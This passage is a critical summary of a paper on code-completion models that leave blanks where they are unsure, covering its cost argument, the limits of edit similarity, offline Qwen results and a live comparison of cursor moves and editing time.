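The paper sets out when this pays off. A correct token costs the developer nothing, a blank costs C_blank, and a wrong token costs C_wrong, which includes noticing the error, moving to it and deleting it. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing costs C_wrong × (1 − p) on average. A blank is therefore cheaper when

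p < 1 − C_blank / C_wrong

For example, if filling a blank takes two seconds (C_blank) and repairing a wrong token takes five (C_wrong), the model should leave a blank whenever its best guess is less than 60% likely to be right. The argument depends on C_blank being smaller than C_wrong, which may not be true for near misses, where fixing a small typo can be faster than typing a name from scratch.

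The model of developer effort also assumes that a correct token takes no effort, which the Code4Me labels contradict. When a developer ignores an exact match and types the line by hand, the model still counts the effort as zero.

The experiments use 1 − ES as an estimate of total cost and count a blank as one character. This fits the theory poorly, as the shopping-cart line shows.

| Output | Character edits | 1 − ES |
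|---|---|---|
| `total -= item.price` | 1 | 0.053 |
| `total += item.` and a blank | 5 | 0.263 |
| `total += item.cost` | 5 | 0.263 |
| `total = total + item.price` | 9 | 0.346 |

The blank and the wrong field name have the same edit distance, although the theory assumes that the blank takes less work to fix. The wrong operator has the smallest edit distance, but it may be the most serious mistake if the developer misses it. The correct rewrite has the largest edit distance, although the developer could leave it unchanged. The researchers note that edit similarity may not reflect how serious an error is. Dibia and colleagues also found that edit similarity was only loosely related to the effort of correcting code.

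The offline results suggest that most of the improvement on this measure doesn't come from blanks. On 523 cases where annotators had confirmed that a blank was necessary, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average score of 60.75 out of 100 before training (lower is better). Training on developers' final code, without any blanks, lowered it to 39.29. Training with blanks lowered it to 37.73, and a further stage of reinforcement learning to 36.38. Replacing every uncertain token with a blank, using one fixed threshold, brought no net improvement, so the model has to learn where a blank is useful.

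Training with blanks also affected ordinary completions, and exact match and edit similarity again gave different results. For the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, exact match barely changed, from 46.74% to 46.49%, but edit similarity fell from 83.19 to 77.97 because the completions that weren't exact matches were, on average, less similar to the reference.

The strongest evidence for placeholders comes from live use. In a comparison covering 1.8 million interactions, developers using the model that could leave blanks made 37% fewer cursor moves and spent 31% less time reading and editing each completion (2.3 seconds instead of 3.3). Its suggestions were slightly longer, so shorter output can't explain the saving. The paper describes the other model only as one that always writes complete code, so some of the difference could come from training, as it did in the offline tests. The live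 comparison measured time and cursor movement but not correctness, so a completion would count as a saving even if the developer filled in the blank but missed a wrong operator earlier in the line.
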